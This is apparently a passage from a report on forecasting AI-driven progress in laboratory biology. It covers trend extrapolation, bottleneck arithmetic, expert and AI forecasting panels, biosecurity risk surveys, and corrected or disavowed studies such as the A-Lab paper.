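In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that the benchmark trend is misleading. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task. An expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. This is the more serious criticism for a forecaster, since a constant gap would only delay the projected date by a fixed amount.

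Laboratory work poses difficulties that no software task does, including the need for tacit knowledge that people gain at the bench. The time a task takes is also a less clear measure of difficulty in biology than in software, because most of a ten-day experiment may be spent waiting for cells to grow, while a programmer who takes ten hours over a task is working for most of that time.

An equivalent trend for experiments would be hard to build. METR runs each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and can in principle finish them in a day. A thousand runs on living cells would take a large laboratory months, and by then developers would have released a newer model. For now, the software trend is most relevant to the software side of laboratory work, such as analysing data and programming the robots.

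### The protein structures due in the 2070s

Extrapolating from a trend can also underestimate progress. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) imagine an analyst around 2015 using results from CASP, a competition in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% at the first contest in 1994 to 32% at the twelfth in 2016. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, predictions would have become nearly as good as experiments in the 2070s, but AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020.

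Accuracy had risen by 18 percentage points in 22 years, or about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 80%, for example, in about 2075. An exponential projection, based on the past doubling time of roughly 18 years, would have given a date of about 2040. The two dates differ by 35 years, and both are at least two decades too late.

The trend failed because it measured the progress of a set of methods that DeepMind then replaced. By 2016, experimenters had spent decades filling the structure database, the competition gave a clear definition of success, and deep learning had already transformed image recognition. In hindsight, those conditions were a better guide than the scores. But many other problems met some of the same conditions, and Generous and colleagues doubt that anyone at the time had a sound basis for predicting such a breakthrough within a few years.

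Two cases compare AI's results with what earlier trends would have produced. An AI weather model called FourCastNet runs about 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would not have provided that speedup until 2045. AI has also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier pace of 2,500 a year. The materials case is weaker than it sounds because these are computer predictions, and chemists still have to make the materials and find uses for them.

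These cases show that AI can break a steady trend, but not how often it does, because Generous and colleagues chose only cases where it had. Estimating that would also require data on fields where researchers applied deep learning and progress continued at the old pace.

A forecaster can still allow for a break in the trend without predicting one. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance that a new method makes the existing trend irrelevant. The chance of this happening within ten years is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). A ten-year forecast should then give the trend line only 60% of the weight and put the rest on much earlier dates. The 5% is a judgement, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

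### Finding the step that limits the rest

AlphaFold's success did not speed up the rest of drug development, such as animal studies and human trials. Forecasters can account for this with bottleneck analysis, in which they identify what limits the whole process and what could remove that limit.

The National Academies applied this approach to security in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a report for the Department of Defense. Its framework for judging how much concern a biological capability deserves covers how easy the technology is to use, how fast it is developing, what limits its use, and whether advances in other technologies would help. It also covers the expertise and resources a user would need, how suitable the result would be as a weapon, and how well a country could prevent or respond to an attack. For each capability, the committee listed the current bottlenecks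 and the developments that could relieve them.

This gives planners developments to watch for even when they can't estimate the dates. For the Illinois phytase work, for instance, the list might include the learning model's weak predictions as a bottleneck and a large, consistent set of enzyme measurements as the development that could relieve it. An analyst would then pay more attention to funding for such a dataset than to a faster chatbot.

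The National Academies applied similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 report on the life sciences. Because the specialist tools depend heavily on data, the committee recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials start looking for a capability if researchers collect the kind of dataset that would make it possible.

Automation alone cannot remove some bottlenecks. Adrienne Hoarfrost of the University of Georgia told the 2024 workshop that scientists can grow fewer than 1% of microbes in the laboratory. Robots cannot speed up experiments on the rest until someone learns how to grow them. More often, the bottleneck is a step that works but takes time, and forecasters can calculate its effect with simple arithmetic.

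### A 20-day cycle

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory takes 20 days to complete one design-build-test-learn cycle. Its scientists spend 4 days on design and 6 on handling, which includes assembling DNA and preparing samples. The assay, which involves growing the cells and measuring the result, takes another 10. The laboratory then buys an AI system that makes design 10 times faster and robots that make handling 3 times faster.

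| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 days | 0.4 days |
| Handling | 6 days | 2 days |
| Growth and assay | 10 days | 10 days |
| Whole cycle | 20 days | 12.4 days |

The cycle is 1.6 times as fast (20 ÷ 12.4), although the suppliers can truthfully advertise improvements of 10 and 3 times. Better AI and robots would not help much more. Unless growth and assay also become faster, the cycle would still last 10 days even if design and handling took no time, so it could be at most twice as fast as it was originally. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share.

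The example also shows where to spend money. Starting from the original 20 days, the AI system alone would save 3.6 days by making design 10 times faster, and the robots alone would save 4. An assay that halved the time for growth and measurement would save 5 days, more than either. A faster assay would matter even more once the laboratory had the AI and the robots, because growth and measurement would then take up 81% of the cycle. Halving them would shorten the cycle to 7.4 days, whereas making design another 10 times faster would save less than nine hours.

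If AI models continue to improve at the pace METR has measured, the 4 days of design may shrink to almost nothing within a year or two. That would save this laboratory at most 4 days out of 20.

### Two ways round the limit

The twofold limit applies to the time one cycle takes. A laboratory can get more results from each cycle by running experiments in parallel, since a thousand dishes of cells grow as fast as one. If the hypothetical laboratory tested 96 variants in its original cycle and now has the robots and incubators for 960, it produces 77 results a day instead of 5, about 16 times as many, though each result still takes 12.4 days.

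It can also stagger the batches. The robots need only two days to handle each one, so with incubator space for five batches, they could start a new one every two days, and results would arrive every two days after the first. Companies already run parallel experiments on a far larger scale. Chris Gibson of the drug developer Recursion told the National Academies workshop that the company's automated laboratories ran millions of experiments a week, partly to discover early which candidates would fail.

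Parallel experiments help most when they don't depend on one another. If the choice of the next experiment depends on the last result, extra incubators sit empty until that result arrives. Among the self-driving laboratory projects described earlier, Rapp and colleagues tested three designs a round for 20 rounds, while the Illinois team tested 448 variants over four rounds. Running many small rounds uses less material and gives more chances to learn from the results, but running a few large ones suits slow experiments because there are fewer waits.

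The other way to get around the limit is to need fewer cycles. For example, the project might finish in 4 cycles instead of the usual 10 if a better model predicts more accurately which designs will work.

| | Cycles | Days per cycle | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | 10 | 20 | 200 days |
| Faster design and handling | 10 | 12.4 | 124 days |
| Better prediction only | 4 | 20 | 80 days |
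| Both | 4 | 12.4 | about 50 days |

Better prediction alone makes the project 2.5 times as fast, which no improvement in design speed or handling could do. With both kinds of improvement, it is four times as fast. An AI may therefore contribute most by choosing better designs, even if it takes as long as a person to choose them. A forecaster who records only the length of a cycle will miss this improvement, so forecasts need a separate trend line for the number of cycles per finished project.

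The two approaches can reinforce each other. Hoarfrost described a "closed loop" in which experimental results go back into the model and improve its predictions, so a laboratory that runs many experiments in parallel now may need fewer cycles later. The reduction in cycles depends on how much the data from one project help with the next, and measurements of one enzyme may be of little use for another.

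Even when AI speeds up discovery, later steps can still take most of the time needed to deliver a medicine. Suppose discovery takes 200 days, and safety testing and preparation for manufacture take a further 300. Making discovery four times as fast cuts the total from 500 days to about 350, so the medicine arrives about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave 300 days. A planner with a countermeasure deadline needs to know the speedup for the whole process.

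### Putting a date on a bottleneck

Bottleneck analysis shows how much faster a process could become, but not when. Forecasters can estimate a date by projecting each step separately and adding up the results.

After the same invented laboratory has bought the robots but before it buys the AI, design takes 4 days, handling 2, and growth and assay 10, so a cycle takes 16 days. If AI then halves the design time every year and nothing else changes, the cycle falls to 14 days after one year, 13 after two and 12.5 after three. An analyst who looked only at the total and extended the first year's one-eighth drop would expect an 11-day cycle in just under three years. Projecting the steps separately shows that the cycle can never fall below 12 days, because handling, growth and assay still take that long.

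Getting to 11 days requires faster handling or a quicker assay, such as one that gives a reliable answer from younger cells. An assay that nobody has invented yet may have no trend to extend, so a forecaster has to ask experts to estimate when it will be available.

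## Forecasts by experts, generalists and AI

An expert asked when a faster assay will be available may say that it "could well arrive in a few years". One listener might take this as a 30% chance and another as 80%, and no later event can prove the statement wrong. Over several decades, researchers have developed ways to express such opinions as numbers and check them. Panels have already been badly wrong about AI in biology twice, once by expecting too little of AI and once by expecting too much.

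### From an opinion to a number

The organiser first writes a question that someone uninvolved could resolve. "Will AutoDNA spread to other laboratories?" is too vague, because people could disagree about what counts as spreading. A better version is "By 31 December 2028, will a laboratory outside Shanghai Jiao Tong University publish results from its own working copy of AutoDNA?" The organiser should still say whether a copy with different robots would count. Like a claim about a capability gap, the question needs to specify a task, an actor, conditions and a date.

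Each forecaster then writes down a probability without seeing anyone else's, because people tend to move towards the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior, and afterwards they exchange reasons. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND devised in the 1950s, the organiser collects anonymous estimates, sends everyone a summary of the numbers and the arguments, and asks for new estimates. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds, and the summary can give the whole group a fact that only one person knew.

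In an invented example, five people answer the AutoDNA question. In the first round they say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The person who said 90% explains that a laboratory abroad has already bought the equipment, and in the second round the five forecasts are 35%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 80%.

The organiser might combine the answers by taking the median, or middle value, which rose from 30% in the first round to 60%. The first-round average was higher, at 38%, because one extreme answer pulls an average but hardly affects a median. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments, uses the median when it combines a team's answers to yes-or-no questions. Using the median protects a group from one member's unfounded answer, but in this example the extreme answer came from the only person who knew about the purchase.

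When the date arrives, the organiser can score the forecast. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answered 50% scores 0.25.

| Group's median | Score if a copy appears | Score if no copy appears |
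|---|---|---|
| 30% (first round) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% (second round) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Exchanging reasons will have greatly improved the group's score if the foreign laboratory succeeds, but worsened it if the equipment is never unpacked.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36), and a worse score of 0.33 by exaggerating to 90%.

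A single result is weak evidence of anyone's skill, so organisers average scores over many questions. They also compare people only on similar questions, since some are much harder than others. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081 in October 2025 on a public leaderboard where lower scores are better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but planning and building a laboratory takes much longer than 300 days.

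### The risk if AI passes a virology test

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, published what it described as the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports the answers of 22 superforecasters and 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

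Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each describing something AI might be able to do by early 2026. The second set of estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some other event has happened.

The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other scenarios raised the risk by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. If the risk were 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 14%, compared with 3% if it were 0.3%.

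Most specialists expected AI to reach the capabilities in these scenarios between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 with the teams, they found it had already matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

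A conditional forecast can still be useful when the forecast of timing is wrong by more than five years. An ordinary forecast of an epidemic combines judgements about how soon AI will pass the test and how high the risk will be if it does. Suppose, with invented odds, that a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing by early 2026, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it passes and 0.17% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once AI has passed, the planner can replace the 10% with 100% and get 1.5% without reconvening the panel. The planner couldn't work this out from the overall figure alone.

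The planner still has to trust the 1.5% forecast, and people who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged how passing would affect the risk. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. A forecaster asked to imagine AI passing a hard virology test in 2026 will probably imagine rapid progress in AI generally, including abilities that the test doesn't measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections: a party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy after its victory wouldn't show that the victory caused it. The study therefore doesn't show that holding down AI's score on the test would cut the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points.

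The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The strongest version of these measures also required developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary. Planners should be cautious about relying on the 0.4% figure, because Kimi K3 and other capable models are already free to download, and the US screening policy of November 2026 applies only to researchers with federal funding.

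### What 77 people expected of the beginners

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of beginners would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report each group's median forecast in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

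| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate and overestimated the AI group's result by a factor of five. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

The superforecasters were almost right about beginners without AI, so nearly all their error was about how much AI would help. The virologists mostly misjudged the beginners without AI, overestimating the internet group by 23 percentage points. They expected AI to add only another 10 points, not much more than the 8 that the superforecasters expected. Virologists do this work every day and may have forgotten how hard it is to learn, though the survey can't confirm this.

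The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. With only 17 virologists, the differences were not statistically significant. Still, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than three-quarters of the samples Parry and colleagues redrew from the data. The result is some evidence for including generalists on a panel, but it is a poor reason to leave out virologists, who know things about the work that generalists would otherwise have to guess.

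The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower. The exercise resembled a Delphi survey, except that participants also saw a real result. Because they saw the result and the other forecasts together, it is impossible to tell which of the two narrowed the range.

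The new panel's median of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. The first panel had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test, and AI had done so by the time of the new survey. The new question also counted some outbreaks with fewer deaths, which should have raised the figure. The new panel had different members, some of whom may not have known that AI had met the condition. The panel may also have given less weight to a written test. A planner who switched to 1.5% in 2025 would have had a figure five times the new panel's median.

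Before any repeat of the trial, the forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk under different possible results. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a 2026 trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded. They evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles, since a fivefold increase in success roughly doubled their estimate of the risk.

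The forecasters predicted that the AI group's actual success rate would be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would make the result vary much more. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial of that size could easily produce anything from 2 to 10 completions. The forecasters may have moved their estimates too close to the first result. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that ruined participants' plans, so 7% may be too low for the models now available.

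### Two errors in opposite directions

One simple reading is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves at tests and overestimate how much that improvement helps with physical work. If so, planners should move a panel's dates earlier for what AI can answer, plan or program, and later for what people achieve with their hands.

Another possible explanation for both errors, which has less to do with AI, is that respondents overestimated human performance. To predict when AI would match the virologists, they had to guess how well the virologists would do, which the institute measured only after the survey. For the trial, they had to guess how well beginners would do. They clearly overestimated the beginners and may have overestimated the virologists too. Overestimating people makes a human benchmark look harder to beat and a laboratory task look easier to finish. Organisers could reduce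 this problem by measuring human performance first and giving the result to the panel.

Two studies with different panels can't settle which explanation is right. Older forecasts are useful here because they cover many more technologies.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. By the institute's first assessment, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

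The participants had underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. One of the questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

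Both the superforecasters and the experts had been too optimistic about physical technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. These errors fit the pattern of the two biology studies, and overestimating people can't explain them. But they come from only a few technologies, and climate machinery, unlike a laboratory robot, has to reach industrial scale.

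Across all the settled questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. A panel's time is therefore probably better spent judging whether a trend will break than estimating the trend itself.

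The tournament also tested whether argument would bring forecasts of the larger risks closer together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected experts and superforecasters to converge, but they didn't. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population by 2050 at 1.5%, while experts put it at 8%, although only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The narrower range of forecasts after the Active Site trial suggests that a measurement may bring forecasters together more readily than months of discussion.

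### Military forecasts for 2020

Defence planners often need forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead, because a major weapon can take two decades to develop after the basic science is ready. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated how true each forecast had turned out to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

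The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and under 50% for other fields. An automated laboratory combines both kinds of technology, so a planner might reasonably trust forecasts about its software more than forecasts about its machinery. But even good forecasts about information technology can be too late, and this scoring method would not show that.

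Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology had reached readiness level 8, gone on sale or entered at least experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. A device predicted for 2020 that appeared in 2005 therefore counted as a success, even though a planner relying on the forecast would have expected it 15 years later. Another study they discuss, by Fye and colleagues, allowed a margin of error on either side of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1995 for 2020, the event had to happen between about mid-2012 and mid-2027. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead met this standard. Much of the difference between Kott and Perconti's 76% and this 14% may come from the definitions, and the lower figure is more relevant to a planner who needs a date.

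The 0.76 figure also leaves out technologies that appeared but that no one in the sample had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the study's most serious limitation, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it never imagined as from one that arrives late. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, so the study provides no direct evidence about biology forecasts.

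There is a little evidence on Delphi forecasts over such long periods. Kott and Perconti cite a study of mental health care in which a 1981 panel judged whether each of 18 developments would happen by 2011, and got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The panel probably had some skill, but 18 yes-or-no questions can't show how much, or whether exchanging reasons contributed to it.

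### Forecasts by AI

AI systems can now make forecasts too, by searching for news and data, reasoning about them and giving a probability. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. AI had nearly caught up with them by the summer of 2026.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

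| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference between professionals and bots was far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead, though four of them beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so adding forecasters to a group helps only if they are good enough.

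Other comparisons put AI about level with the best people. Bots took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, in a field of hundreds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, but warns that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and now relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the institute's conclusion. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found that language models match them in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026.

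For planners, AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a human forecaster who works with an AI company, estimates that a model can do a week's research in half an hour. A defence ministry could ask for forecasts on every step of a laboratory's work and repeat them each week, a workload no human panel would accept. Some governments have already tried AI forecasting. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

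But the contests use questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Planners want conditional forecasts, and when the institute tested AI on these about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, as human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Anyone using AI to forecast self-driving laboratories should therefore check its record on questions about AI separately from its overall score.

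### Events too rare to score

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still object that the 0.3% estimate can't be checked any time soon, because decades may pass without a human-caused epidemic of that size.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and one of 1.5% gets 0.000225. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, and the difference between them is negligible. More years of data would help only slowly. The chance of a century without an epidemic would be 22% if the true annual risk were 1.5%, and 74% if it were 0.3%. A hundred years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about three.

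Supporters of forecasting reply that a rare event depends on steps that people can check much sooner. The Active Site survey covered one such step, beginners' laboratory skills. Forecasters could also predict whether a second laboratory will reproduce AutoDNA's results by 2028, or whether any AI agent will meet half of LabBench's criteria for designing experiments by the end of 2027, when the best score so far is 9%. Within a year or two, planners could see whether a panel keeps getting such questions wrong, which would give them reason to doubt its estimates of the larger risk.

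Judging forecasters by their past accuracy works best for forecasts of capability and helps much less in deciding whose estimate of the risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. In the Active Site survey by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median estimate of the outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

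Some of the disagreement is also about steps for which no laboratory result exists, such as whether anyone with the necessary skill would want to cause an epidemic, so better scores on biology questions won't resolve it. A planner can reasonably use the best-scoring forecasters to estimate when a laboratory will be able to do something, but should test decisions about protection using risk estimates at least as far apart as 0.005% and 1%, because about half of the panel's answers fell outside that range.

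## False, exaggerated and missing evidence

Human and machine forecasters depend on what laboratories report about themselves. In December 2023, anyone forecasting how soon robots would discover new materials would probably have started with a recent paper in *Nature*, which reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In January 2026 the journal published a correction acknowledging that the compounds were not necessarily new to science. Even a skilled forecaster who started from the 41 compounds would have carried the error into the forecast.

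### Five ways to be misled

In an honest error, researchers believe a result that is wrong. Hype presents a real result as more important, reliable or general than it is. In fraud, someone invents or alters results, usually for money or a career. In deliberate deception, a government or company misleads a rival about what it can do. In secrecy, a laboratory withholds true results but makes no false statement.

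| Cause | Usual effect on the estimate of a laboratory's capability |
|---|---|
| Honest error | Either way, but more often too high in published work |
| Hype | Too high |
| Fraud | Too high |
| Deliberate deception | Too high if the aim is to deter or impress, too low if it is to surprise |
| Secrecy | Too low, if analysts read silence as inability |

Published errors tend to be too favourable because researchers write up a mistaken success, while a mistaken failure usually stays in a notebook.

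If planners overestimate their own laboratories, the capability gap looks smaller than it is and they may invest too little. If they overestimate a rival's, they may spend heavily to match a capability the rival doesn't have.

Rob Carlson of Planetary Technologies told the National Academies workshop that many claims about AI in biotechnology would not come true any time soon, and that this hype diluted serious discussion. Other participants said hype can also cause unwarranted fear and bad investments. But analysts can also err by dismissing every impressive claim as hype. Most specialists, for example, expected AI to reach the virology test milestone years later than it did. Jolene Lau, who studies competitors for a drug company, suggested setting benchmarks and basing decisions on what people have achieved, which guards against both mistakes.

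### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a self-driving laboratory for inorganic powders, a class of material that includes battery electrodes. Software proposes a recipe for a target material, and robots mix the ingredients, heat them, grind the product and measure how the powder scatters X-rays. The angles and strengths of the scattered beams depend on how the atoms are arranged, so software can estimate how much of the product is the target by comparing the measured pattern with the expected one. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software tries another recipe.

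Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, a success rate of 71%. For 52 of the 58 targets, they knew of no earlier report of a synthesis.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected publicly and then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material.

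Their most common objection was that a target could look new when it was only an ordered version of a known disordered compound. In a disordered crystal, different elements share one set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. The mistake could happen because the database that supplied the A-Lab's targets lists only ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions. It leaves out disordered structures because they are hard to compute. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have almost identical X-ray patterns, so a good match doesn't show which one the robots made.

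Leeman and colleagues found this problem in 24 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly. Three compounds were already in the standard database of known structures, and five were probably lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s. Some products had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none.

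Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to Palgrave's first criticisms with more data. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). This is a reasonable defence of the automation, but not of the word "novel" in the paper's title, which readers would naturally take to mean new to science.

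In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The team removed another compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The corrected paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

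| | As published in 2023 | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Description of the targets | Novel | New to the laboratory's software |

The corrected paper counts a target as made whether the product is ordered or partly disordered, so the critics' main objection no longer affects the success rate. The robots made a requested powder about 63% of the time, which is still a useful capability. The original paper overstated that rate by eight percentage points. Its error was much larger for a planner who wanted to know how fast robots discover new materials, because Leeman and colleagues put the number of new materials at zero and the correction doesn't replace the original count of 41. Nobody disputed that the robots had run about 350 experiments in 17 days, and the critics called many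 aspects of the work impressive.

The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* also repeats the original figure, crediting the A-Lab with 41 new compounds. An analyst who relies on reviews to save time needs to look up the current version of any paper that strongly affects a forecast.

### The study that MIT disavowed

Szymanski and colleagues had a real laboratory and real measurements. The second case concerns a paper whose data MIT does not trust at all.

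MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The paper described a large American company that introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order, so that the tool's effect could be measured by comparing those who had it with those still waiting. It reported that the tool led to 44% more materials discovered and 39% more patent applications, and that the best researchers' output nearly doubled while the bottom third benefited little. Forecasters had lacked a randomised trial of AI in working laboratories, and the paper appeared to provide one.

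The paper was a preprint, meaning that its author had posted it online before any journal had reviewed it. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu of MIT called it "fantastic", as Futurism recounts. Official bodies then relied on it:

- On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented it to the US Congress as one of three case studies.
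- On 1 April, the president of the European Central Bank cited it as evidence that AI helps high performers most in complex work (Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*).

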